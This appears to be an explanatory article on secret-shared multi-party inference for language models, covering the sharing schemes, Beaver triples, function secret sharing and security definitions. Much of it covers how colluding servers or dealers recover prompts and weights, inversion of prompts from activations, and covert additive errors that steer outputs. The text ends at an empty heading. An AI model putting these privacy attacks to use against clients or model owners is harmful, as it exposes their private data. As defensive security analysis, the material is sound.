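# Collusion between computing parties in secret-shared model inference

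## How secret-shared model inference works

Secure multi-party computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. Researchers apply it to machine learning mainly to keep both the user's prompt and the company's model private. A user who sends a prompt to a hosted language model reveals it to the company that runs the model. If the company instead sent users the model to run themselves, it would give away the weights, the billions of trained numbers that it usually treats as a commercial asset.

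In secret sharing, the client, who has the prompt, and the model owner, who has the weights, each split their numbers into random-looking pieces called shares. They send the shares to two or more computing parties, normally servers under separate management. The servers run the model on the shares, and each ends up with a share of the answer. The client combines these to get the full answer. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the language model LLaMA-7B this way in *PUMA*, with one model owner, one client and three computing parties.

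The protection lasts only while the servers keep their shares separate. Servers collude when they combine their shares or otherwise coordinate their actions. The non-collusion assumption is that no group of more than t servers will do this. Here t is the corruption threshold, the largest number of parties an adversary can control while the guarantee still holds.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems that run Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on hidden data. Of these, 24 use multi-party computation, 17 use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt, and 19 combine the two. Forty-nine protect both the input and the weights. The largest model in the audit run under conventional cryptographic protection dates from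 2024 and had 13 billion parameters, while production models exceed a trillion.

### Three ways to split a number

Secret sharing uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Real systems use a limit such as 2⁶⁴ or 2⁶¹ − 1, but a limit of 101 is enough to show how the method works.

Additive sharing is the simplest scheme. To share the number 7 between two servers, the client draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, and sends it to server A. Server B gets the difference, 7 − 60 = −53, which is 48 modulo 101. Server A's number reveals nothing about the secret because the client drew it independently. Server B's 48 reveals nothing either, because every secret from 0 to 100 would have produced 48 for exactly one choice of A's number. With n servers, the client draws n − 1 random numbers and sets the last share to the secret minus their sum,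 modulo 101. Nobody can rebuild the secret without all n shares, so t = n − 1, but this also means that the servers can't rebuild it if any one of them loses its share.

Replicated sharing among three servers, often called 2-out-of-3 sharing, makes arithmetic faster but has a lower threshold relative to the number of servers. The client splits x into three additive pieces and gives each server two of them. For x = 7, the pieces might be 60, 33 and 15, which sum to 7 modulo 101. The first server then holds 60 and 33, the second 33 and 15, and the third 15 and 60. Each server lacks one random piece and so learns nothing about x, but any two servers together hold all three pieces, so the threshold is t = 1.

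In Shamir's 1979 scheme, the client picks a random polynomial of degree t whose value at zero is the secret, and gives server i the polynomial's value at i. Any t + 1 servers can rebuild the secret, and any t of them learn nothing about it. With t = 1 the polynomial is a straight line. For the secret 7, working modulo 101, the client might pick 7 + 40z, so three servers receive 47, 87 and 26. Any two servers can work out the line from their points and compute its value at zero (the first two compute 2 × 47 − 87 = 7). A single server learns nothing, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that server's point.

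If a Shamir-based system only stores secrets, its designer can set the threshold t anywhere below the number of servers, which makes the scheme attractive for larger groups. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most protocols for neural networks support at most four parties, and use Shamir sharing to support more. They also pack several secrets into one polynomial to reduce traffic. Packing k secrets into a polynomial of degree d lowers the threshold to d − k + 1. Eleven servers using degree 5 could tolerate five corrupted members with one secret per polynomial, but only three with three secrets per polynomial.

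### Adding and multiplying on shares

A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, and the servers can add shared values without exchanging messages. Suppose the client's input is x = 7, with shares 60 and 48, and the model's weight is w = 5, with shares 90 and 16. To compute x + w, server A computes 60 + 90 = 49 modulo 101 and server B computes 48 + 16 = 64. The two results add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101.

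Multiplication is harder because the product (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) contains the cross terms 60 × 16 and 48 × 90, and neither server holds both factors of either one. The standard solution is the Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. Someone prepares these shares before the input arrives. In the example, a = 20, b = 30 and c = 600, which is 95 modulo 101.

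| Value | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Weight w | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Random a | 70 | 51 | 20 |
| Random b | 55 | 76 | 30 |
| Product c = ab | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| d = x − a | 91 | 98 | 88 |
| e = w − b | 35 | 41 | 76 |
| Result xw | 21 | 14 | 35 |

Each server first subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w. The servers then send each other these differences and add them up, which cryptographers call opening the values. Both now know d = 88 and e = 76. They can't learn anything about x or w from these numbers, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. Whatever x is, some value of a would have produced 88.

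Because x = d + a and w = e + b, the product xw equals (d + a)(e + b), or c + db + ea + de. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Both servers know d and e and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of xw alone. Server A computes 40 + 88 × 55 + 76 × 70 + 88 × 76 = 16,888, which is 21 modulo 101. Server B computes 55 + 88 × 76 + 76 × 51 = 10,619, which is 14 modulo 101. Only server A adds de, because both servers know its full value and it must be counted once. The shares 21 and 14 add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

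A triple can be used safely only once. If the servers used the same a to mask a second input of 9, they would open 9 − 20 = 90 modulo 101, and they could subtract 88 from 90 to learn that the two inputs differ by 2.

In many systems, a separate party called the dealer generates the triples and distributes shares of them in advance. The dealer knows a, so it must not reveal a to a server that has seen d. The two servers can instead generate the triples between themselves. *SecureML*, an influential two-server design from 2017, describes two ways to do this, one using homomorphic encryption and the other using oblivious transfer, in which a receiver collects one of two messages without the sender learning which. It also describes a much faster variant in which the clients help generate the triples, but this requires the further assumption that no server colludes with a client.

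Replicated sharing needs no triples, because every cross term has a server that can compute it. Take the pieces 60, 33 and 15 for x, and 90, 10 and 6 for w. The first server computes 60 × 90 + 33 × 90 + 60 × 10, which is 82 modulo 101. The second and third do the same with their own pieces and get 72 and 83. The three results add up to 35 modulo 101. Each server now has one piece of the product and needs two, so it adds a random mask to its piece and sends the masked piece to a neighbour. The three masks cancel out. Each server sends one number per multiplication. With arithmetic modulo 2, as in the semi-honest protocol of Furukawa, Lindell and colleagues in *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority*, each server sends one bit for each AND gate.

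To multiply two secret values with Shamir sharing, each server multiplies its shares of them, and the products lie on a polynomial of degree 2t. Recovering that polynomial takes 2t + 1 points, so there must be at least 2t + 1 servers, and fewer than half of them may be corrupt. To bring the degree back down to t, the servers add a shared random number to the result and send the masked shares to one server. That server reconstructs the masked product and reshares it among all the servers at degree t. Each server then subtracts its share of the random number.

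### From one product to a whole model

A neural network layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Running the Beaver procedure separately for every pair of numbers would use much more communication than necessary, so Mohassel and Zhang use a triple of matrices instead. The servers hold shares of random matrices U and V and of their product Z = UV. They open the input matrix minus U and the weight matrix minus V, then apply the same formula with matrix products in place of ordinary products.

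Matrix triples greatly reduce how many numbers the servers must open. Multiplying 128 tokens of text, each represented by 768 numbers, by a 768-by-768 weight matrix takes about 75 million multiplications. With separate triples, the servers would open two numbers per multiplication, about 151 million in all. With a matrix triple they open 688,128. Most of these are masked weights, and the weights stay the same between queries. Reusing a mask on an unchanged value reveals nothing new, because the two masked values are identical. The servers can therefore open the masked weights once and afterwards open only the 98,304 masked inputs, with a fresh mask for each query.

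Sometimes the weights need no protection. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the model as public by default and hides only the prompt and everything the model computes from it. Each server can then multiply its share by the known weight. Modulo 101, multiplying the shares 60 and 48 by a weight of 5 gives 98 and 38, which again add up to 35. The servers still need triples for attention, where a Transformer multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt.

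Model weights and inputs are decimals, but the schemes above handle whole numbers, so systems multiply each decimal by a power of two and round it. Each product then has twice as many fractional bits, and the servers must cut the excess. Mohassel and Zhang proved that if each server truncates its own share, the rebuilt result is almost always off by at most one unit in the last place. For 64-bit arithmetic and values below 2³², the chance of a larger error is at most 2⁻³¹ for each truncation.

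The remaining operations are nonlinear, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), its smoother variant GeLU, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These involve comparisons, and a server cannot determine from a random-looking share whether the hidden number is negative. According to Das and colleagues, nonlinear steps use most of the resources in private inference, while matrix products use most of them in ordinary inference.

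One approach replaces the function with simple pieces. Dong and colleagues approximate GeLU by zero below −4, by the input itself above 3, and by two polynomials in between. Their servers compute shares of bits that mark which interval contains the hidden input, evaluate the polynomials on shares, and use the bits to select the right piece. The approximation differs from GeLU by at most about 0.014.

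Function secret sharing, or FSS, splits the function as well as the data. A dealer turns a function into two keys, and one key alone does not reveal which function it came from. Each server applies its key to the same public input and obtains a share of the function's value. To evaluate a function on a hidden number x, the servers hold shares of a random mask r and open x + r. The dealer has prepared keys for the function shifted by r, so evaluating them at x + r gives shares of the function at x. For example, to compute the ReLU of the 35 from the worked example with r = 80, the servers open 115, which is 14 modulo 101, and evaluate their keys at 14 to obtain shares of 35.

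These keys are built from distributed point functions, each of which has a chosen value at one secret position and is zero everywhere else. Xue and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which each server grows a binary tree of pseudorandom numbers from its own seed. Corrections built into the keys make the two trees agree everywhere except the secret position, so the servers' outputs combine to give the chosen value at that position and cancel at all others. Comparison functions are built by combining point functions. As with triples, each mask and key is used only once. Ma and colleagues give every hidden number its own mask and keep the size and shape of the keys the same for every mask, since variation would leak information.

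Each layer takes shares as input and produces shares as output, so layers can be chained together. Dong and colleagues follow this rule throughout, so their security argument does not depend on the model's depth. *SecureRouter* (2026) extends the rule to the choice of model, describing a router that picks one expert model from a pool to answer a query and keeps that model's index in shares as well.

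### What counts as secure

A claim that such a protocol is secure means little unless its designers state how corrupted parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may do anything. For example, it might return 15 instead of 14 at the end of the worked example, and the client would then reconstruct 36 with no sign of an error. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume semi-honest behaviour, four defend against malicious parties, and three are unclear.

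Privacy is formally defined through simulation. A protocol is private against a coalition of corrupted parties if a computer program, given only the coalition's own inputs and outputs, could produce a fake record of what the coalition sees during the run, and nobody could tell it from a real one. The coalition then learns nothing from the run beyond what it could work out from its own inputs and outputs.

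The worked example passes this test for one server. During the multiplication, server A sees its own five shares (60, 90, 70, 55 and 40) and the two numbers that server B sends (98 and 41). Each of these seven numbers is uniformly random and independent of the others, whatever the values of x and w. A program that isn't given x = 7 or w = 5 can therefore imitate server A's record perfectly by drawing seven random numbers from 0 to 100. It cannot imitate both servers' records together, because the two shares of x would have to add up to 7.

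If parties may be malicious, the security definition must also cover correctness. It compares the real run with an imaginary one in which everyone gives their input to an incorruptible referee, who computes the answer and gives each party the output it is entitled to. The protocol is secure if an adversary could also achieve in the imaginary run anything it can achieve in the real one. In the imaginary run, its main power is to choose the corrupted parties' inputs.

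Some designers accept a weaker guarantee than simulation. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-party framework for small neural networks, avoids the rounding problem by sharing real numbers directly. Its standard of "practical security" lets an observer narrow down a private value as long as the remaining range is infinite or too large to search. The simulation definition would forbid this partial leak.

The full definition covers only the computation, so the answer may still reveal secrets. In the example, the client knows that the input was 7, receives 35, and can divide to find the weight. Real models are much harder to invert, but Dong and colleagues state that their system does not defend against attacks based on inference results. Das and colleagues note that the architecture, matrix dimensions and prompt length usually remain visible.

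### Why the work moved to outside servers

The people who own the data could in principle run the protocol themselves, each as one party. Mohassel and Zhang argue against this because every client would have to stay online and take part throughout, and because protocols for more than two parties that tolerate a corrupt majority are significantly less efficient and scale badly. With two outside servers, the clients secret-share their data once and leave, and the servers can use fast two-party techniques. Mohassel and Zhang's security definition allows an adversary to corrupt any number of clients but at most one server.

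*Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier two-party protocols for matrices that consist mostly of zeros. These protocols required one of the computing parties to know the data in plaintext, which limited them to two data owners. When the data owners and the computing parties are separate groups, any number of owners can contribute.

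Assuming that the servers don't collude also allows more efficient protocols. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) attributes the popularity of two-server designs to the lighter cryptography they permit, such as homomorphic encryption that supports only addition instead of the much heavier kind that supports any computation. In these designs, the model owner and the client can both hand over their shares and take no part in the computation.

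Papers use "two-party" for different arrangements, so it can be hard to tell which one a system uses. Das and colleagues use it for protocols that run directly between the client and the model's server, whereas Ma and colleagues use it for two outside servers that receive the client's shares. In the direct arrangement, the client keeps one of the two shares of the prompt, so nobody can reconstruct the prompt without the client's help. A dealer weakens this protection, because a dealer who told the model's server the mask a would let it compute x as d + a. In the outsourced arrangement, other organisations hold both shares, and the client has to rely on them not to collude.

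## What pooled shares reveal

In the worked example, server A holds 60 as its share of the prompt value x, and server B holds 48. If B sends its share to A, A adds the shares to get 108 and subtracts 101 to find x = 7. If B also sends its share of the weight, A adds 90 and 16 to get 106, which is 5 modulo 101. This is the same kind of addition the client does at the end of every run, when it adds 21 and 14 to read the answer, and it requires no code-breaking.

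The leak can be one-way. Once B sends A its share, 48, A knows the prompt value, but B learns nothing new unless A sends back its own share, 60. An employee who copies B's files for A therefore harms the client as much as a deal between the two companies would.

### What falls in a real run

After running a Transformer, the servers hold shares of the prompt, the output, and every activation (the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next). If the model owner hid the weights, the servers hold shares of those too. The same addition recovers all of these values. Where the weights are public, as they are by default in the system of Ma and colleagues, the servers already know them, and pooling exposes the prompt, output, and activations.

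Pooling shares takes little traffic compared with the protocol itself. In GPT-2, a 128-token prompt becomes 98,304 numbers, so one server's share of it takes up about 0.8 MB at eight bytes per number. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-2 on prompts of this length using function secret sharing, and the two parties exchanged 0.82 GB per run. Sending the share that reveals the prompt would add less than a thousandth of that. Stealing a model takes more traffic but is still feasible. One share of Llama2-13B's weights would take up about 104 GB, a quarter of the 419 GB of keys that the dealer in *Sigma* sends out for a single query to that model.

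Colluders can recover a prompt from pooled shares of the model's activations, its internal numbers, without the shares of the prompt itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most chatbots, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Its algorithm, SipIt, uses this to recover the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose activation matches. With the first token known, the attacker finds the second the same way, and so on. For a 128-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most 6.4 million trials, whereas checking whole prompts could take 50,000¹²⁸.

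Secret-shared runs round their numbers, so colluding servers would have to look for the closest match instead of a perfect one. Experiments suggest recovery doesn't depend on ideal conditions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports a method that uses gradient descent to search for an input matching the last layer's activations. It recovered the exact text in 73% of cases in its baseline setting and 96% in its most accurate one. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) covers longer inputs, including medical dialogues and coding requests, and reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. Its attacks still recovered text close in meaning when noise added to the activations badly damaged the model's answers.

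Some of these attacks require the model's weights, which colluding servers have because the weights are public or the servers can pool their shares of them. Given the weights, the prompt determines every activation, and any one layer's activations are enough to recover the prompt. A server therefore protects very little by deleting its share of the prompt if it keeps its share of layer 20's activations.

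Pooled keys also reveal secrets. In the earlier function secret sharing example, the dealer prepared two keys for the ReLU function shifted by the mask r = 80, and one key alone hides the shift. A coalition holding both keys can evaluate them at all 101 possible inputs and add the results. The sums are zero for inputs 30 to 80 and then rise to 1, 2, 3 from input 81, so the shift must be 80. The servers had openly computed the masked value 14, so the coalition can subtract 80 modulo 101 to get 35, the value the mask hid.

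### Which coalitions are large enough

The number of servers that must collude depends on how the client split the secret. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a large enough coalition exists if each organisation independently has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to pool its records. The one-in-ten figure is invented and serves only to compare the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Smallest coalition | How it finds x = 7 (modulo 101) | Chance |
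|---|---|---|---|
| Additive sharing, two servers | Both | 60 + 48 = 108 | 1% |
| Replicated sharing, three servers | Any two | 60 + 33 + 15 = 108 | 2.8% |
| Shamir sharing, three servers, t = 1 | Any two | Servers 1 and 3: (3 × 47 − 26) ÷ 2 = 14 ÷ 2 | 2.8% |
| Additive sharing, two servers and a dealer | Any two of the three | Dealer and a server: 88 + 20 = 108 | 2.8% |

Adding a third server under replicated sharing makes the arithmetic more efficient, but three pairs of servers could then collude to recover x, instead of one. Each server lacks only one share, which both of the others hold. If the client instead split x additively among three servers, all three would have to collude, and the chance would fall to 0.1%. Shamir sharing among eleven servers with t = 5 would lower it to about 0.03%, since at least six would have to collude.

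These figures depend heavily on the servers being independent. If one parent company owns all of them, or one court can order all of them to hand over their records, then either all are willing to collude or none are, and the chance of collusion stays at 10% however many servers there are.

A coalition of up to t servers, where t is the threshold, learns nothing from its shares even with unlimited computing power. Keys for function secret sharing give weaker protection, because they hide their secret behind pseudorandom numbers that a powerful enough computer could in principle distinguish from truly random ones. With ordinary Shamir sharing, t + 1 servers can reconstruct the whole secret.

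Packed sharing, which Zhang and colleagues use to reduce traffic, lets coalitions of certain sizes learn part of the secrets. In the earlier example of eleven servers, with degree 5 and three secrets per polynomial, three servers learn nothing and six can rebuild everything. A polynomial of degree 5 has six unknown coefficients, so four shares leave only two of them free, which is too few for three independent secrets. Four servers therefore learn one equation linking the three secrets, and five learn two. Modulo 101, the secrets have about a million possible combinations, which four servers can cut to 10,201 and five can cut to 101.

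### A dealer and one server

A system with two servers and a dealer relies on three organisations not colluding, although its designers usually call it a two-party system. In the worked example, the dealer knows the mask a = 20, and each server saw the opened value d = 88. The dealer and either server can therefore compute x = 88 + 20 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. They can recover the weight in the same way from e = 76 and b = 30. The other server cannot detect this.

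In designs based on function secret sharing, one party and the dealer can together recover every number in the run. In *Sigma*, the dealer picks a random mask for each intermediate value, and both parties see the value with its mask added. The plain values stay hidden only because neither party knows the masks, so a party that gets the masks from the dealer can subtract them from the values in its log. Gupta and colleagues prove security against an adversary that controls one of the two parties, and they assume a trusted dealer.

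The dealer could do harm with much less than the full list. Whether the sum of r and some threshold wraps past the limit is one bit of information about r. In the ReLU example, r = 80 and a threshold of 50 add up to 130, which wraps. A server that learned this would know that r is at least 51. From the masked value 14, which it has already seen, it could then conclude that the hidden number lies between 15 and 64, which rules out about half the possibilities. This is why Ma and colleagues keep all such bits in shares. They assume a "conceptual dealer" that stands in for whatever process produces the masks and keys, so anyone who deploys their system has to decide who will produce them.

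If the servers generate their own random material, no dealer can betray them, but this is slow for function secret sharing. According to Xue and colleagues, the two servers need a round of messages for every level of the tree inside each key. Their design puts the dealer inside a protected hardware module in each server. The module holds both the masked value and the mask, and they acknowledge that function secret sharing then adds no formal confidentiality inside it. Someone who extracted the contents of one module would have the combined information of a dealer and a server. Xue and colleagues leave physical attacks on the modules out of scope.

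### A client and one server

Colluding with one server normally doesn't help a client get the company's weights. Mohassel and Zhang explain that clients only upload their own data, so a server that colludes with them learns nothing beyond what those clients already know. A client can still try to work out the weights from the answers it receives, but it could do that without colluding.

This changes if clients produce the triples, as in the faster variant of *SecureML*. A client that prepared the example's triple knows b = 30. If one server tells it the opened value e = 76, the client computes 76 + 30 = 106, which reduces to the weight, 5. With matrix triples, the client would know the whole mask V and could recover an entire layer from a single opened matrix. Mohassel and Zhang were concerned with training, where the recovered coefficients would indirectly reveal other clients' data, so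 this variant needs its extra assumption. They describe a similar weakness in an earlier design, where an outside provider gave clients triples to compute on each other's data. A client who colluded with the provider would immediately learn the others' data.

Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes an attack that gives a client the model's weights directly. The setting uses homomorphic encryption instead of secret sharing, but the roles are similar, with a client, a model provider, and an outside server that does the computing. The server works on data encrypted under both the client's and the provider's keys, so the client can read the result only after the provider does its half of the decryption. A malicious server returns the encrypted weights in place of the encrypted answer. The provider can't see what the ciphertext contains, so it does its half, and the client finishes the decryption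 and reads the weights. The provider could inspect each result first, but it would then learn the answer to the client's private query.

In a two-server system with secret shares, the equivalent trick requires both servers to cooperate. They send the client 90 and 16, their shares of the weight, instead of 21 and 14, and the client adds them modulo 101 to get 5. The model owner handed over its shares before the run and takes no part in it, so it doesn't see the exchange.

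### Why more cryptography between the servers does not help

Extra masks, fresh shares after every layer, and encrypted links between the servers do not protect the input x from colluding servers, because those servers receive every number these measures produce and hold every key they use. Together they are equivalent to one computer running all the servers' programs, which can reconstruct x as easily as the answer.

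Disguising the input wouldn't protect it if the servers could finish the computation and open the result without the client. They could run the client's input through a model of their own that returns its input unchanged. In the worked example, they would replace the weight 5 with 1, and the result would open to 7. To keep the input safe from all the servers at once, someone outside the coalition must keep something the servers need, such as a decryption key. A client that secret-shares its input among outside servers keeps nothing of that kind. Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, call the situation "hopeless" once there are enough malicious parties to rebuild the secret.

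*A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* lets each client pick its own servers and threshold, where earlier designs made all clients agree on both. A cautious client can pick more servers, or ones it trusts more, but its privacy still lasts only while the number of colluding servers stays within its threshold.

In classic multi-party computation, the parties own the inputs. If two companies hold 7 and 5 and want to multiply them without showing each other their numbers, an adversary who controls both companies already knows both numbers. The simulator, the program that has to fake a convincing record of the run, gets the corrupted parties' inputs, so it can run the whole protocol by itself and produce a perfect record. This satisfies the formal definition of privacy, but only because no honest party has an input to protect.

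This reasoning fails when the computation is outsourced, because the client who owns the 7 isn't one of the computing parties. The adversary may control every server without controlling the client. The servers have no inputs of their own, so the simulator has to guess the 7. It would succeed once in 101 tries, and essentially never with 64-bit numbers. No secret-shared protocol for outside servers can meet the definition under full collusion, so designers prove security only against coalitions of up to t servers. The main protocol in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* has a related condition: it is secure when at least one honest party has an input. Correctness can be checked even if every server is corrupt, because a run can leave evidence that lets anyone verify the answer, as Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014) showed in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*.

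The non-collusion assumption allows both servers to study everything they receive, and the client's prompt is still safe as long as they study it separately. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for privately retrieving documents to feed to a language model, assumes that its servers may try to infer what they can but share no information beyond what the protocol defines.

### Why nobody notices

Colluding servers have no reason to break the protocol. They can compute every share correctly, send every message on time, and return 21 and 14, so the client gets the right answer, 35. They would return the same two numbers whether or not B had told A about the 48. *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026) describes this kind of party in a system for hospitals and banks, whose participants follow the protocol exactly but may log the activations that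 pass between them.

Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) observe in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the person who shared the secret can't tell that the holders have pooled their shares unless she can watch an unprotected channel between them. Proving it to a judge is harder still. If one organisation secretly controls enough of the servers, there is no channel to watch, because it already has all the shares it needs. Their scheme for catching colluders excludes this case, since no scheme could help.

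Protections against malicious servers don't detect pooling either, because they check whether the servers computed correctly. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) built a two-server system for decision trees, models that classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. The client checks each answer using a secret key, and the check is secure against one malicious server. Two servers that pool their information and then compute honestly would always pass the check. They could also use the pooled information to forge answers. Li and Zhang leave resistance to collusion for future work and consider collusion unlikely between independent cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

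Collusion could be slightly easier to spot in their system because its servers never need to communicate with each other during a run, so an auditor who found traffic between them would have a reason to ask about it. In ordinary secret-shared inference, the servers exchange hundreds of megabytes or more per query, and an extra 0.8 MB would be hard to pick out. In either case, the servers' operators could collude through a channel that no auditor is watching, such as by mailing a hard drive.

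Even if a leaked prompt turns up, it doesn't show how it leaked. Under 2-out-of-3 sharing, every pair of servers recovers the same value, so the value can't identify the pair. The prompt could also have leaked from the client's own laptop. Colluders can leave even less evidence by rebuilding the secret inside a second secure computation, which lets them avoid showing each other their shares.

### Combining old records

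Anyone who obtains both servers' shares can combine them long after the model has run. If A stores 60 today and B stores 48, the two records will still add up to 7 modulo 101 in ten years. By then one company may have bought the other, both may have gone bankrupt and sold their archives, or a hacker may have broken into each in different years. The non-collusion assumption therefore has to hold for as long as the records exist, which may be much longer than the client's relationship with either company.

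In a two-server system, one server can prevent pooled shares from exposing a query by deleting everything it holds about that query, because the other server's records alone reveal nothing. It must delete its shares of every layer, since one layer's activations are enough to recover the prompt. If there was a dealer, it must delete its masks too, or it could still combine them with the remaining server's log to recover the prompt. The client cannot check that these deletions have happened.

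The client and the dealer draw new random numbers for each query, so pooling the records of Monday's query reveals nothing about Tuesday's. This separation is lost if the dealer generates all its masks from one stored seed, because anyone with the seed can regenerate every mask. Weights are more exposed than prompts because their shares stay on the servers for as long as the company offers the model, and pooling them once reveals the weights permanently. A server that knows the weights still can't read later prompts on its own, because each new prompt has fresh masks.

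When shares are kept for a long time, the security analysis needs a different kind of adversary. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, by Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, describes a mobile adversary, which may eventually corrupt every party but only a limited fraction of them in any one period. The usual defence is to refresh the shares between periods. For example, A adds a random 25 to its share and B subtracts 25 from its own, giving 85 and 23, which still add up to 7 modulo 101. A hacker who stole A's old 60 last year and steals B's new 23 this year gets 83, which reveals nothing about the secret. Refreshing works only if the servers delete their old shares, so it protects against thieves but not against two servers that both kept copies.

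## Correctness checks and how many parties may be corrupted

The servers that hold a client's data in shares also produce the client's answer, and a dishonest server can falsify that answer without learning anything about the data. In the worked example, server A can change the answer from 35 to 36 by sending 22 instead of 21 as its share, and the false share looks as random as the true one.

A server can shift a prediction by a chosen amount without knowing what the prediction is. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob et al., 2026) describes a two-server system that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. The drug's owner splits the description of the molecule between the servers and adds up the two shares they send back. The system stores numbers with 16 fractional bits, so a server that adds 2¹⁶ = 65,536 to its share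 raises the prediction by one unit. On the logarithmic scale that chemists often use for binding strength, the drug would then appear to bind ten times as tightly. Like most work in this field, the paper assumes semi-honest servers, so its security claims don't cover a server that does this.

### Errors that a server adds blind

A server can also introduce errors in the middle of a run. In the multiplication, server B should send A its share of d, which is 98. Suppose B sends 99 instead and uses the resulting total, 89, in its own arithmetic. The servers' result shares are then 51 and 90, which add up to 40. That is 8 × 5, so B has raised the client's input by one without knowing that it was 7.

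Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2015) showed in *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* that in several standard semi-honest protocols, every cheating strategy has the same effect as adding numbers to values inside the computation. The cheater has to choose these numbers without seeing the values.

A cheating server can steer a neural network by adding constants to its shares, without knowing the hidden values. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) describes what such a server can do to each common function. Suppose the input to a ReLU is the hidden value 35, and server A first subtracts 40 from its share, turning 21 into 82. The hidden value becomes −5 (stored as 96, since numbers above 50 stand for negative ones), and the ReLU returns zero. The same subtraction would make the ReLU return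 zero for any positive value up to 40. With softmax, adding a large constant to one score pushes that option's probability to one and the others to zero, so a server running a language model on shares could use this to pick the next word.

Jagielski and colleagues designed attacks on training to answer the argument that established companies won't cheat because getting caught would damage their reputation. Their attacks poisoned models and reconstructed exact training examples, with essentially no risk of detection. They tested the attacks by simulating the computation on ordinary, unshared numbers, which leaves out the rounding in a real protocol. They expect this omission to matter little, and note that the rounding steps could give an attacker further openings.

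Errors can also expose private data. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malicious client used additive errors during inference to steal the server's weights. Xue and colleagues warn of selective failure, in which a server learns something from whether its error had any effect. For example, a server could subtract a large constant from the input of one ReLU. If that input was negative, the ReLU returns zero either way and the answer stays the same. If it was positive, the answer may come out wrong, and the client may complain or send the query again, which would tell the server that the hidden input was positive.

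### How a tag catches one cheating server

The standard defence attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed with a secret key, to each hidden value. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced a widely used version in the SPDZ protocol, described in their 2012 paper *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. The servers hold the key only in shares, so no single server knows it. In the example the key is 40, with A holding 17 and B holding 23. The tag on a value is the key times the value, so the output 35 has the tag 40 × 35 = 1,400, which is 87 modulo 101. The servers hold this tag in shares too, say 50 and 37.

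The servers can compute the output's tag without seeing the key, because tags follow the same arithmetic as values. The tag on a sum is the sum of the tags. For a product, the servers also need shares of the tags on a, b and c, which come with the triple. Here those tags are 93, 89 and 63, so the Beaver formula gives the product's tag as 63 + 88 × 89 + 76 × 93 + 40 × 88 × 76, which is 87 modulo 101. The last term contains the key, 40, and each server computes its part of that term from its own key share.

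Suppose A alone changes its output share from 21 to 22. The output becomes 36, which needs the tag 40 × 36 = 1,440, or 26 modulo 101. To get from 87 to 26, A has to raise the tag by 40, which is the key. A knows only its own share of the key, 17, so all 101 possible keys look equally likely, and it guesses right with probability 1/101. A larger error doesn't improve the odds, because for any error and any change to the tag, exactly one key would make the two match. The hidden values don't affect whether the check catches the error, so A learns nothing about them from a failed check.

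Checking a tag requires the key, but a server that knows the key can forge every later tag. Damgård and colleagues therefore postpone the check until the end of the run. Until then, the servers compute with the values they have opened, such as d = 88 and e = 76, without knowing whether they are correct.

At the end, the servers jointly draw random multipliers, say 3 and 5, and combine the opened values into 3 × 88 + 5 × 76, which is 38 modulo 101. They combine their tag shares in the same way. Each server then commits to its shares of the combined tag, the output, and the output's tag, which fixes these numbers while keeping them hidden. The servers reveal the key, 40, only after everyone has committed. They open the combined tag, which is 5, and confirm that 40 × 38 = 1,520 is also 5 modulo 101. Finally, they open the output and check it against its own tag.

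The random multipliers stop errors from cancelling out. If A raised d by 1 and lowered e by 1, their plain sum would stay the same and the check would pass. With multipliers of 3 and 5, the weighted sum would change by −2. A can't plan for the multipliers because the servers draw them after A has made its errors. Damgård and colleagues also guard against faulty triples, in which c differs from ab, by testing each triple against a second one that the servers then discard.

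### Error probabilities in real systems

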